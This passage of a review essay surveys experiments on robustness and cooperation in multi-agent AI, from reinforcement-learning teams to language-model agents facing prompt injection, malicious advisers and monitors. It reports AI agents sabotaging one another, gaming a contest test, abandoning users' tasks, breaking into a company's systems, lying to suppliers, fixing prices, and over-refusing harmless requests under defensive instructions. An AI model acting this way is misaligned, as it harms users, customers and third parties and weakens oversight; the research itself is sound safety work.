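| One side | 52.9 | 38.9 | 34.8 / 90.9 | 47.5 / 27.6 | 50.8 / 10.4 |
| Reaching goals | 29.1 | 22.4 | 8.9 / 37.7 | 28.0 / 17.8 | 27.1 / 5.6 |

The selfish agent's score more than doubled in every task when it could send messages. To find out why, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a decoder that turned messages back into maps. The cooperative agents' maps showed truthfully where they had been, while the selfish agent's maps were false. The selfish agent had learned which messages raised its score, without being programmed to deceive. When the agents had no cells to compete for, sending messages made no difference.

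The table also bears on the claim about outside safeguards. A filter that blocked all messages would stop the deception, but in two of the three tasks it would lower an honest team's score by about a quarter. Blocking only the selfish agent's messages worked about as well as retraining the whole team, but that filter works only if the selfish agent has been identified, and a false map looks as plausible as a true one. Retraining changed the agents themselves, without a filter. However, the team had adapted to only one selfish agent, and Blumenkamp and Prorok left the training of both sides together for later work.

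### Does good cooperation predict robustness?

In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran 82,620 experiments to test whether the teams that cooperate best also cope best with disturbances. If so, cooperation researchers could safely concentrate on cooperation. Across 18 tasks, simulated teams controlled robot hands, drones, traffic lights and the voltage in power grids. The researchers changed one training setting at a time and then disturbed each team in 13 ways, by falsifying what agents saw, altering what they did or changing the physical conditions. Some disturbances were random, and an attacker chose others to do as much harm as possible. The researchers measured robustness, which is how well a team did during a disturbance, and resilience, which is how well it recovered afterwards.

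When disturbances were mild, better cooperators were also more robust, but this link weakened roughly linearly as the disturbances did more damage. Robustness to one kind of disturbance was also a poor predictor of robustness to another. A team that coped with altered actions could fail when its observations were wrong, and a team that coped with small errors in every member could fail when one member went badly wrong. An agent that deals with strangers has to handle this last case, so these results support the design-first claim only for mild disturbances.

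In *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) also found that teams trained against one attack often resisted it well but did much worse when the attacker disrupted coordination between members. The researchers therefore split the team at random in each training game, hid the two groups from each other and sometimes replaced members' actions with ones that had little to do with the other group. The agents learned to cover for each other, and in a battle with eight soldiers, one of them disabled, they won 88% of the time.

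Li and colleagues also identified training choices that affect robustness:

- Giving all agents one shared network, a common way to speed up learning, often made teams less robust, though it still helped when the agents were alike.
- Teams did better when the critic, the part of the algorithm that estimates how well things are going, learned faster than the agents' behaviour changed.
- More random exploration during training helped with two of the three algorithms.
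- Robustness kept changing after cooperation had levelled off, so it was better to save the team at its best point than at the end. Li and colleagues chose that point partly by its robustness score, so some of this improvement was guaranteed.

With the best settings for each task, cooperation improved by 53% on average, robustness by 35% and resilience by 60%. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same measures to choose the settings. They still suggest that cooperation and robustness can improve together. But a designer who looks only at the cooperation score can lose robustness without noticing, as happened in an example Li and colleagues give.

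Robustness is also hard to divide among the members of a team. Suppose two robots have to carry a sofa across a river together, by a bridge or through a tunnel. If one prepares for a closed bridge and the other for a flooded tunnel, each has a sensible plan, but they set off in different directions. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (Qu, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal counterexample of this type and proves that the agents' choices are compatible if they all prepare for the case that is worst for the team.

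Qu and colleagues tested their method on the heating and cooling of buildings. When both climate and season differed from those in training, the better of its two versions scored roughly 10–40% higher than ordinary training. They tested changes in the environment and sensor noise, not hostile partners, but the same problem would arise if separate security teams each protected one agent.

### Why adversarial training leads to self-sabotage

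Adversarial training can prepare an agent for attackers by having it practise with an opponent that earns a reward when the agent fails. This works well in games like Go, where an opponent can win only by finding real weaknesses, but in a cooperative game the opponent can make the agent fail by refusing to cooperate. Lauffer and colleagues observed this in Overcooked with two earlier methods that reward agents for scoring badly with unfamiliar partners. The agents stood in front of the plate dispenser so that nobody could serve soup. Lauffer and colleagues call this self-sabotage, because the agent that blocks the dispenser also loses its own reward. Its partner learns nothing useful, because no way of cooking would have helped.

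The following game has the same structure as one they analyse. Two cooks meet in a narrow passage, and both receive the score shown.

| | Partner keeps left | Partner keeps right | Partner drops the soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner keeps left | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Learner keeps right | 0 | 1 | −1 |

A partner trained to make the learner fail will always drop the soup. Lauffer and colleagues therefore allow the partner only behavior that would be best for itself with some possible teammate. This rules out dropping the soup, which is never best, but allows keeping right, which is best with a teammate who keeps right. If the learner always keeps left, the partner can keep right and expose a fault that the learner can correct. The learner ends up choosing each side half the time, and then averages 0.5 with any partner that meets the condition.

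An algorithm can't check every possible teammate, so their method, Rational Policy Gradient, enforces the condition indirectly:

1. The adversary gets a practice teammate of its own, called a manipulator.
2. The adversary learns only to score well with the manipulator, so it has no reason to sabotage anything.
3. The manipulator earns its reward when the adversary's habits turn out badly for the learner. It works out how its own behaviour will change what the adversary learns next, and adjusts accordingly.
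4. The learner practises with the adversary and corrects its faults.
5. After training, the researchers discard the manipulator.

In a small Overcooked kitchen, agents from one version of this method scored 240 with both familiar and unfamiliar partners. Agents from the two earlier methods scored 220 and 240 with familiar partners but about 2 and 1 with unfamiliar ones.

The results were more mixed in a game in which two agents gain by collecting coins of the same colour. Agents that had practised only with copies of themselves scored 0.16 against one kind of attack and 0.96 against another. Agents trained with two versions of Rational Policy Gradient scored between 0.72 and 0.88 against both. But the version that did well in the kitchen game scored only 0.25 against the first attack. An agent can therefore cooperate well with unfamiliar partners and still do badly against one that looks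 for its weaknesses.

The condition also limits which attackers an agent learns to handle. The agent can learn to handle a greedy dealer, because lying is the dealer's best policy with a trusting assistant. It won't learn to handle a rival shop that only wants the sale to fail, unless the designer gives the adversary that goal. But practice would help little against such a rival, since an agent can't cook well with a partner who always drops the soup. The agent has to find another partner, and engineers can help by giving agents lasting identities and keeping records of their past behaviour. The agent's own training has to prepare it for a partner who cooperates just enough to take advantage of it.

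### Training against an exploiter that learns

Savcı (2026), in *Learning to Contest*, examines a partner of this kind, one who takes more than a fair share. Six agents share a resource for 100 rounds. Suppose that it is one delivery slot a day, and that each agent either claims the slot or yields:

- If one agent claims, it gets the whole slot.
- If several claim, a fraction *c* goes to waste and they split the rest equally.
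- If nobody claims, the slot goes to the agent that has received least so far.

An exploiter that always claims gets everything if the others keep yielding. If the worst-off agent claims as well, each of the two gets (1 − *c*)/2. With *c* = 0.3, each gets 0.35, whereas yielding would have left the worst-off agent with nothing and the exploiter with 1. The worst-off agent therefore gains by resisting as long as *c* is below 1. But claiming when nobody is cheating only causes waste, so the agents have to judge from past behaviour how many exploiters they face.

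Savcı measures exploitation by a gain ratio, the exploiter's share of everything delivered divided by a fair share:

gain ratio = (exploiter's total ÷ everyone's total) ÷ (1/6)

A ratio of 1 means the exploiter got its fair sixth, and a ratio of 6 means it took everything. Two existing methods for training fair agents failed in opposite ways. Agents trained with one method always yielded, which wasted nothing but gave an exploiter a ratio of 6. Agents trained with the other always claimed, which kept the ratio at 1 but wasted up to 90% of the resource even when everyone was honest.

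Savcı's own agents practised against exploiters that learned. After each stage, a new exploiter trained against the current team, and the team then practised against all the exploiters so far. Savcı then tested the team by freezing it and training a fresh exploiter against it. Across four values of *c*, the gain ratio was between 1.20 and 1.51, so the exploiter took 20–25% of the total instead of 17%. Agents with the same network that had practised only against a fixed adversary, which always claimed, allowed ratios of 1.90 to 2.24, or 32–37% of the total. Simpler schemes with one or four learning exploiters did about as well where Savcı tried them, so the benefit seems to come from training against an adversary that learns.

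These ratios look less reassuring against an exploiter that cannot be deterred. The learned exploiters had found that early cheating provoked resistance, so they waited until near the end of the game to cheat. A simple program that claimed in every round reached a ratio of 1.28 with *c* = 0.3 and 3.93 with *c* = 0.9. At *c* = 0.9, an agent that resists gets only 0.05 of a slot. The ratio measures a share of what remains after waste, so a high ratio can also mean that the conflict destroyed much of the resource.

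One exploiter is also harder to notice in a larger team. When Savcı put agents from the six-member team into a team of 24 with *c* = 0.9, one learned exploiter reached a ratio of 8.8, taking 37% of the total instead of its fair share of 4%. Under the Byzantine bounds, by contrast, any group of four or more machines can tolerate one faulty member.

Savcı then gave agents that use the existing fairness methods the same practice against learning exploiters. These agents improved but were still either wasteful or easier to exploit than Savcı's. Savcı concludes that the goal they pursue is at fault. That would count against the design-first claim, because it would mean that adversarial practice cannot make up for a goal chosen under the good-faith assumption. However, those agents also had simpler networks, which may explain part of the difference.

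Hand-written rules sometimes did better than learning. When any conflict destroyed the whole slot (*c* = 1), rules like tit for tat held learning exploiters to a ratio of exactly 1 without waste, while Savcı's learned agents allowed about 1.8. Unlike the rules, the learned agents retaliated only some of the time.

### What robust training costs with honest partners

An owner whose partners are mostly honest will want to know how much this preparation costs when nobody attacks. In several experiments it cost very little:

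- With no exploiter present, Savcı's agents delivered 97–100% of the resource.
- In the small kitchen, the robust agents of Lauffer and colleagues scored 240 together, the same as a cook that had practised only with its copy.
- Qu and colleagues found that robust training did not necessarily lower scores in the original environment, and sometimes raised them. They think it reduces the mistakes agents make because each sees only part of the situation.
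- In a less predictable version of the StarCraft game, the team of Lee and colleagues did better than its rivals even without an attack.

Other results do not make clear how much robustness reduces performance with honest partners. In the coin game, two of the robust versions finished training with rewards of 0.65 and 0.93, compared with 0.98 for agents that practised with copies of themselves. But the agents had different training partners, so these figures do not measure performance with honest partners. Blumenkamp and Prorok's main results for the retrained team all include the selfish agent, so they do not show how that team would perform if every agent were honest again. Fujimoto and Pedersen tested attacks but no defence.

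In experiments that measured performance both with and without attackers, teams trained without attackers did much worse when one appeared, while teams trained with attackers lost little or no performance when none was present. This is a good reason to include attackers in training from the start. It is less certain that robust training generally does so little harm to cooperation, because ordinary training may not have produced the best possible cooperators. Li and colleagues achieved large gains from better settings, which suggests that standard methods could be improved considerably.

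Training agents against overly severe disruptions can also backfire. Qu and colleagues found that agents became overcautious and won less often when they trained for changes much larger than those they later met. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, attacking too many members at once made it harder for the team to learn at all. The right amount of practice depends on how strong an attack the developers expect, so they need at least a rough threat model.

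### What the games leave out

Most of these teams are small. Overcooked has two cooks, Savcı's main experiments have six agents, and even the larger StarCraft battles involve only a few dozen. Exploitation rose sharply when Savcı moved from six agents to 24, so results from small teams may not hold in a market with thousands.

The game also computes every score, and Savcı's agents can see how much each other agent has received and how often it has claimed. The washing-machine assistant may not be able to tell afterwards that the dealer exploited it, so it has no reliable score to learn from.

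Honest partners can't leave these games, whereas many well-meaning newcomers left Wikipedia. An agent that resists too readily might do well in Savcı's game but drive away real dealers.

Finally, an agent can practise in a simulation, losing to an exploiter thousands of times without costing anyone money. Developers can't have it practise that way with real dealers, and simulated dealers can try only the moves that the simulation allows, which in most of these games do not include prompt injection.

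## Experiments with teams of language-model agents

Developers can make language-model agents more suspicious without retraining them, by adding a few lines to their starting instructions. This makes it fairly easy to test how suspicion affects both attackers and honest partners.

### The security tax

Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, simulated a research laboratory run by seven agents, which sent each other messages and ran code. One agent managed the project, one controlled the laboratory's robot, and five had other jobs. After the team had processed two messages, the researchers sent one of those five a malicious message designed to make the team destroy equipment. Agents that accepted the message often passed it on in their own words, so it could reach the robot's controller through several other agents.

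The researchers tried four defences, none of which mentioned this kind of attack:

- Passive instructions told every agent to beware of suspicious messages.
- Active instructions also told agents to work against the spread of such messages.
- A passive "vaccine" gave each agent a false memory of having refused a malicious request.
- An active vaccine gave it a false memory of having refused and warned its colleagues.

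The researchers wrote 12 versions of the malicious message and used each three times, giving 36 runs for every combination of model and defence. To measure the defences' side effects, they then sent odd but harmless requests to 30 agents taken from undisturbed runs, for a total of 5,400 trials. The table shows averages over five OpenAI models.

| Defence | Runs in which the attack failed | Harmless requests accepted |
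|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Active instructions and the active vaccine protected about equally well against attacks, but the instructions made agents refuse many more harmless requests from colleagues. A security team that looked only at the attacks would miss this difference. With the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, both sets of instructions stopped every attack, but acceptance of harmless requests fell from 91.7% to 26.1% with the passive instructions and to 16.7% with the active ones. The passive vaccine also stopped every attack on that model and left acceptance at 91.7%.

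The "tax" in the title therefore came from the instructions, not the vaccines. By this measure, the vaccines were a successful retrofit, possibly because a memory shows an agent what a malicious request looks like, while a general warning makes everything unusual look suspect. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) now uses "multi-agent security tax" as a general term for the trade-off, which makes the trade-off sound more universal than the original results suggest.

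The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are out of date. Peigné and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only simple attacks in one setting, and that accepting odd requests is an imperfect measure of cooperation. An owner might well want an assistant to question some odd requests.

### What a warning does when nobody attacks

Later experiments with other models found similar drawbacks. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave each agent in a group a number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to settle on one of those numbers. No agent had a reason to prefer any particular number. With the model Qwen3-14B, groups succeeded 75.4% of the time when their instructions said that everyone was honest and 59.1% when the instructions said that malicious agents might be present, although everyone was honest in both cases. The warned groups also took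 about twice as long. The researchers did not test instructions that mentioned neither honesty nor malicious agents, so some of the gap may come from the reassurance rather than the warning.

When Berdoz and colleagues added malicious agents to a group of eight honest ones, the groups mostly failed to agree on a number before time ran out, and they rarely agreed on a wrong one. A single malicious agent was enough to prevent agreement. Nine machines running a proven protocol can tolerate two Byzantine faults, but these agents were improvising their own way of agreeing.

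*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) used a four-player game called the stag hunt, in which each player chooses stag or hare. If all four choose stag, each gets 10. A player who chooses hare always gets 3, and one who chooses stag when anybody else chooses hare gets nothing. Before choosing, each player sends the others one word.

When the researchers told agents that everyone could see every message, all four chose stag in 70% of rounds. When they told agents that each could see only its two neighbours' messages, this fell to 5%. When they hid the same messages without telling the agents, all four chose stag every time. Telling the agents that messages were hidden apparently made them cooperate less. The comparison is imperfect because the version without the disclosure also left out the number of players, and that version raised cooperation to 100% even when no messages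 were hidden.

In another condition, one player always announced "stag" and then chose hare. The group could no longer succeed, so the honest players did best by choosing hare for 3 points. Mixtral and DeepSeek models mostly switched to hare for good after the first betrayal, while Qwen and Llama models mostly kept returning to stag. The models that switched averaged 2.42 points a round, and those that persisted averaged 0.45. But a group that switches for good after one betrayal can't recover from an honest mistake, which is a harsher version of the problem with tit for tat.

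GPT-4o's type seems to change with group size, although El Mir and colleagues describe the two types as stable. In the trials where it played honestly, it switched permanently in all 27 with groups of four, but in only 10 of 27 with groups of five and six. A developer who tests an agent in a small group may therefore learn little about how it will react to betrayal in a larger one.

### The lying scout and the lone witness

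Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes one test in which the mistake is trusting too much and another in which it is trusting too little.

In the test for gullibility, a model acting as the listener makes 10 to 15 decisions about a world it cannot see, such as which of several routes to take. It relies on overlapping reports from four scripted scouts, one of whom lies at a fixed rate. Nobody tells the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but a lie will eventually contradict what honest scouts report. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of Sonnet models fell to 0.62, while Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. Newer models generally did better than older ones.

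The test for stubbornness uses what psychologists call a hidden profile. Four agents choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all receive favour the worse candidate, and only individual agents receive the decisive facts in favour of the better one. For the team to choose correctly, an agent has to recognise that its private information matters and share it, and the others have to accept it despite the apparent consensus.

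A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents were right in about 85% of 400 episodes, and groups of the other models in only 17–36%. Tossing a coin would have been right half the time, so discussion usually led those groups to the wrong answer. Human groups have the same weakness. A meta-analysis cited in *Consilience* (2026) found that they spend much more of their discussion on facts everyone already has than on facts only some members have. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) had already adapted the method to language models.

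### Why one setting of trust cannot fix both

Suppose the washing-machine assistant reads several reviews of a washing machine. All but one praise it, and the other reports that the drum fails within a year. The critic may be a rival dealer, or the only reviewer who has owned the machine long enough to know.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the assistant receives 100 such lone reports, 50 true and 50 false. If its developer can adjust only how readily it believes lone reports in general, it will believe true and false ones equally often.

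| Assistant | False reports believed | True reports rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes 30% of all lone reports | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Believes 70% of all lone reports | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Believes 80% of true ones and 20% of false ones | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Making an assistant more trusting of criticism means it rejects fewer true reports but accepts more false ones. To reduce both kinds of mistake, it has to tell true reports from false ones, for example by considering what the critic has to gain, whether the critic's earlier reviews were accurate, and whether the complaint is easy to confirm. Anthropic makes the same argument about human institutions. Courts discount testimony from people with an interest in the case but protect a lone witness. AI agents so far have few such institutions and often have no reputation to lose.

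Agreement is also weaker evidence when those who agree all reason alike, so three copies of a model that reach the same conclusion from the same facts can hardly be counted as three independent confirmations. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents built on the same model gave the same name to a new branch of their code.

Mythos 5 did best on both tests. Greater suspicion alone cannot explain this, because it would have improved the model's results against the lying scout but worsened them with the lone witness. Better judgement therefore seems able to ease the trade-off. However, the evidence comes from one model, tested by its own maker, and nobody has identified which of its many differences from the other models explains its results. The lying scout was also a simple opponent that lied at a fixed rate whatever the listener did, whereas a dealer could choose lies that no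 other source is likely to contradict.

### Agents that mistook a conflict for an attack

Anthropic also tested what agents do when their tasks clash. It gave three copies of the same model access to one computer and told each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. The copies didn't know about each other at first, but each soon found that something was undoing its work.

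With every model tested, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs, and disguised their own code as somebody else's. The experiment had no attackers at the start, and the agents began attacking each other out of suspicion. Stastny and colleagues had seen a milder form of this when agents in their bargaining games disagreed about fairness.

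Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking out the others, or reached the four-hour limit without ending. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. In many of the truces, across models, agents explained their conflicting instructions, removed their malicious code and asked a person to decide. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote: "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon."

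The 98% figure makes the agents' behavior look a little better than it was, because it counts only how episodes ended. In some episodes, Mythos 5 locked out its rivals before making peace. In several others, the agents agreed to a speed contest between their programs, and the losers then abandoned what their users had asked for. In one of these contests, the agent writing in Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but that Rust would probably win. Anthropic concludes that making agents more intelligent, or making each one well behaved on its own, does not automatically lead them to coordinate.

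The experiment suggests that training agents mainly against attackers is risky. Such an agent may learn to treat every obstacle as hostile, and when two of them meet, each will see the other's hostile reaction as evidence that its suspicion was correct.

### Is the trade-off fixed?

In July 2026, during a security test, internal OpenAI models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that one agent had reasoned that it should not harm a real company. Another agent then wrote "GO" on a message board the agents had improvised, and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead.

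Robinson and colleagues tested six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, with malicious and helpful advisers. The models had to find a safe download, pick the best of several online listings without falling for a scam, or choose the code change that repaired a security flaw. They solved about 71% of the tasks without advice. Helpful advice raised that rate by 19.9 percentage points, and malicious advice lowered it by 40.6. Models that did well alone were not reliably better at resisting malicious advice.

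The models could often tell good advice from bad but did not use this judgement when they acted. When the researchers asked them to rate the recommended action from −1 to 1, they gave malicious advice an average of −0.47 and helpful advice 0.54. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about its own models, which understood in the abstract that sources have motives but did not act on this unless prompted.

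Robinson and colleagues tried two remedies. One was a warning that advice might be manipulative. The other, a "vigilance harness", splits the decision into separate queries to the model:

1. One query extracts the action that the adviser recommends.
2. Another rates that action without seeing the adviser's arguments.
3. A third works out what the agent would do without advice.
4. A formula updates the agent's trust in the adviser, from 0 to 1, according to the rating. If the adviser and the agent disagree, the agent follows the adviser only if this trust exceeds its own estimated chance of success.

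The table applies the average changes they report to the scores without protection.

| Protection | Tasks solved with a malicious adviser | Tasks solved with a helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 91% |
| Warning | 49% | 76% |
| Vigilance harness | 67% | 74% |

The harness protects much better than the warning and loses only slightly more of the benefit of helpful advice, so the tradeoff between security and that benefit depends on the method. But the harness still loses about 17 of the 20 points that helpful advice added, although Robinson and colleagues write that it largely keeps this benefit.

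The formula explains much of the loss. Trust starts at 0.5, and with the researchers' settings, a first piece of advice with a positive rating *v* raises it to 0.5 + *v*²/4. Very good advice, rated 0.8, raises it to only 0.66, so an agent that expects to succeed 70% of the time by itself will ignore the adviser. The adviser faces the newcomer's problem from Friedman and Resnick's model, and in tasks with a single decision it gets no second chance to earn more trust.

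If every failure matters equally, the harness is better than no protection when more than about 32% of advisers are malicious, and the warning is better than no protection when more than about 46% are. An owner who loses more to a scam than to a missed bargain would want protection even when a smaller share of advisers is malicious. The designer therefore needs to estimate how common attackers are, as when choosing the best level of forgiveness in the repeated game.

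In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) studied how too much checking can do harm. Four agents each solve part of a password, and the team escapes when one of them submits the whole password correctly. An agent can pay a coin to check a teammate's part. An agent that submits a wrong password dies, but if nobody submits, one agent dies at random. Four of the six models cut their checking by roughly 60–85% when a teammate proved reliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept making more than five checks a game. When the teammate sometimes failed, Gemini's survival rate was 44%, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1, and 99% of Gemini's deaths came from rounds in which nobody submitted.

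The best amount of trust again depended on the partner. With a teammate who was always right, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 3.79 coins and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.08. When the teammate failed in the first two games, Gemini fell to 1.92 and Sonnet only to 2.71. Chen writes that there is "no single best trust policy". But the game was designed to penalize hesitation, and the teammate's failures followed a fixed script. A teammate who was honest only until the stakes were high would be more dangerous to the models that stop checking.

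Some protections barely hinder honest users. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested each of its systems with and without an attack. In one set of programming tasks, a monitor that evaluated every action cut a compromised agent's success rate from 72% to 12%. It wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of the harmless tasks, but the agents tried again, and their completion rate did not measurably change. A less sensitive monitor raised no false alarms, but attacks succeeded 30% of the time. Another defence, in which a separate model summarised whatever the agents' tools returned, lowered the completion rate by 9.2 percentage points even without an attack.

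The monitor is an outside safeguard, so its result supports that claim, at least for agents that work for one owner. An agent can try another command if one is blocked, but an assistant may lose the sale if its message to a dealer is blocked. None of the defences that Hagag and colleagues tested worked against every attack, and they say that using fixed attacks probably made the defences look better than they are.

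*HARP* (2026) suggests that some defences are worse than others on both security and usefulness. Against attacks through information that the agents shared, the defence IntegrityGuard did better than another, LlamaFirewall, on both measures. Other choices involve a trade-off. Against agents that colluded, IntegrityGuard scored 0.88 for security and 0.60 for usefulness on harmless tasks, while a third defence, ToolSafe, scored 0.37 and 0.93, so a designer has to choose between them according to the threat. The evidence so far suggests that better methods and models can reduce the trade-off between security and usefulness, but no experiment has removed it against an attacker who adapts.

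### How often researchers measure both

Nobody seems to have counted how many benchmarks measure how much defences hinder honest users, but *SoK* gives an upper limit for part of the literature. It examined 44 works whose main purpose was to evaluate multi-agent security. Only 16 tested a defence, so at most 16 could have measured this effect. *SoK* recommends reporting performance on harmless tasks separately from security.

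The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) notes that an overly restrictive defence can look secure because the agent has stopped doing useful work. Some newer studies check for this. *MAS-Guard* (2026), for instance, tests whether its protection reduces attacks without materially harming ordinary work.

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 300 attacks and 100 harmless tasks that combines safety and task completion into one score, their harmonic mean. This prevents a system that refuses everything from scoring well, but it can hide large differences between systems. GPT-4o agents under a central coordinator scored 36.5 for safety and 79 for completion, while Gemini 2.0 Flash agents that passed work among themselves scored 43.6 and 60. Their combined scores are nearly equal, at 50.0 and 50.5, but an owner whose system deals almost entirely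 with honest partners would prefer the first, which completes more tasks.

Kavathekar and colleagues ran the harmless tasks only when no attack was under way, so their benchmark does not measure how much honest work a team finishes during an attack. In 42 of the 44 works that *SoK* examined, group membership was also fixed from the start, so no honest newcomers could be turned away or give up.

Task completion is also a narrow measure of cooperation. If the washing-machine assistant became too cautious to discuss delivery days, it could still buy the machine for £360 with Thursday delivery. A benchmark that counts completed purchases would record this as a success, even though Saturday delivery would have been better for both sides.

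## What AI companies saw when they changed the training of their models

Peigné and colleagues made agents more suspicious by changing only their instructions. AI companies can also change a model's training, and in 2026 two of them described side effects of doing so. Anthropic found that training a model to withstand hostile agents had contributed to dishonesty. OpenAI found that models it had trained to work with other agents were doing so without permission. Neither company ran a controlled experiment, so these cases are weaker evidence about causes than the experiments with small teams, but they involve some of the most capable models of their time.

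### A simulated vending machine business

The start-up Andon Labs tests models with Vending-Bench 2, which gives each one $500 and a simulated year to run a vending machine. The model finds suppliers, haggles with them by email, orders stock and sets prices. Some suppliers are frauds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to TechFeed. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines in the same place and can email, trade with and pay each other.

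The work resembles the washing-machine assistant's, but the model is scored only on its final bank balance. Spotting a false price raises the balance, and so does lying to a supplier or keeping a customer's refund. Several Claude models, including Opus 4.7, lied to suppliers and kept refunds. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), they also formed price cartels and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

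Anthropic's training of Claude Opus 4.7 included business skills and robustness against adversarial agents. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the document that describes its tests of that model, Anthropic reported finding that this training had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". It therefore left the training out of Opus 4.8.

The new model made much less money, especially at the highest setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before acting.

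| Reasoning effort | Opus 4.7's final balance | Opus 4.8's final balance | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 | 73% |
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 | 27% |

Anthropic attributes the fall to Opus 4.8 being easier to scam and worse at negotiating. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. In one run, Opus 4.8 spent more than $9,000 on a supplier's "membership". It also accepted about twice the price that Opus 4.7 negotiated with suppliers.

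Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7, though accounts differ on how much. Anthropic writes that Opus 4.8 did not show the same misaligned behaviours. Will Anderson makes the stronger claim that they "disappeared" in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation. Andon Labs found no instance of the earlier lying and power-seeking, but reports that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors. In one case the model agreed prices with competitors and raised those of its main drinks by about 34%. Andon Labs' account is the most reliable on this point because the company ran the test and quotes the model's messages.

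Price-fixing is a difficult case for Cooperative AI because it is successful cooperation. Two sellers who keep their prices high are playing the prisoner's dilemma well, but the payoff table omits the customers who pay those prices. A designer who aims at joint welfare therefore has to decide whose welfare counts. V(*b*, *d*, *q*) would count the customers' losses, since the customers are honest parties too.

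The reasons Opus 4.8 gave for refusing to collude are also less reassuring than the refusals. It tended to mention the risk of punishment, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 had often appealed to ethics. A model that behaves well because it expects misconduct to be caught may behave differently when nobody is watching. Opus 4.8 was also often aware that it was in a simulation, and in one case it worked out that the rules allowed competitors to coordinate prices.

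### How much the removed training explains

Anthropic removed business training and robustness training at the same time, which makes it hard to know what effect each had. Business training might have taught Opus 4.7 to lie, since lying to suppliers is profitable, while robustness training only taught it to spot fraud. Alternatively, robustness training might have taught it to treat everyone as an opponent.

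The figures at maximum effort probably also exaggerate the loss. At that setting, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens (the pieces of text a model generates while reasoning) as Opus 4.7. This filled its working memory, so it had to condense its records more than twice as often as at high effort. Andon Labs suspects that it lost information as a result. The gap between the two models was $7,945 at maximum effort and $2,184 at high effort.

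Some of Opus 4.8's mistakes were unrelated to hostile agents. It often left its machine mostly empty and rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run. Losing the business training might explain the empty machine, but the repeated rewriting looks more like a memory problem.

The cause of the improvement in conduct is equally hard to identify. Opus 4.8 was more honest than Opus 4.7 in many of Anthropic's other tests, and it scored a tenth as high on a measure of overconfidence. Anthropic may have made other changes that would have improved the model's conduct in the vending business anyway.

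A cleaner test would use four copies of one model: one with both kinds of training, one with only the business training, one with only the robustness training, and one with neither. Opus 4.7 roughly corresponds to the copy with both and Opus 4.8 to the copy with neither, so the two informative cases are missing. If the copy with only robustness training resisted frauds and stayed honest, that would mean the business training caused the dishonesty, and the result would give no reason to think that robustness conflicts with good cooperation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, thinks that removing specific training data in this way would help companies investigate misbehaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

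Until someone runs such a test, the case is moderate evidence against the retrofit claim for protections that developers add through training. A filter can act on suspicious messages alone, but training changes the same network that deals with honest partners. Suppose developers train the washing-machine assistant against dealers who lie about their limits, and reward it only for paying less. It may learn to doubt the false £398, but also to invent a rival offer of £300. An honest dealer who breaks even at £290 would match the invented offer and gain £10 instead of £55. The buyer and dealer would still gain £110 between them, but a dealer who discovers that buyers' agents lie has less reason to mention the Saturday van next time.

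### Prompt injection and the safeguards around the model

Prompt injection also succeeded more often against Opus 4.8 than against Opus 4.7 in most of Anthropic's tests, though Anthropic does not connect this with the removed training. Anthropic adds probes, small detectors that check a model's internal activity for signs of an attack, to most of its products for agents. The table gives the share of single attempts that succeeded when the models reasoned before acting. "Computer use" means operating a computer through its screen.

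| Task | Opus 4.7 alone | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 4.7 with safeguards | Opus 4.8 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2.3% | 7.0% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| Computer use | 0.5% | 7.1% | 0.6% | 5.1% |
| Web browsing | 40.0% | 31.5% | 4.2% | 0.5% |

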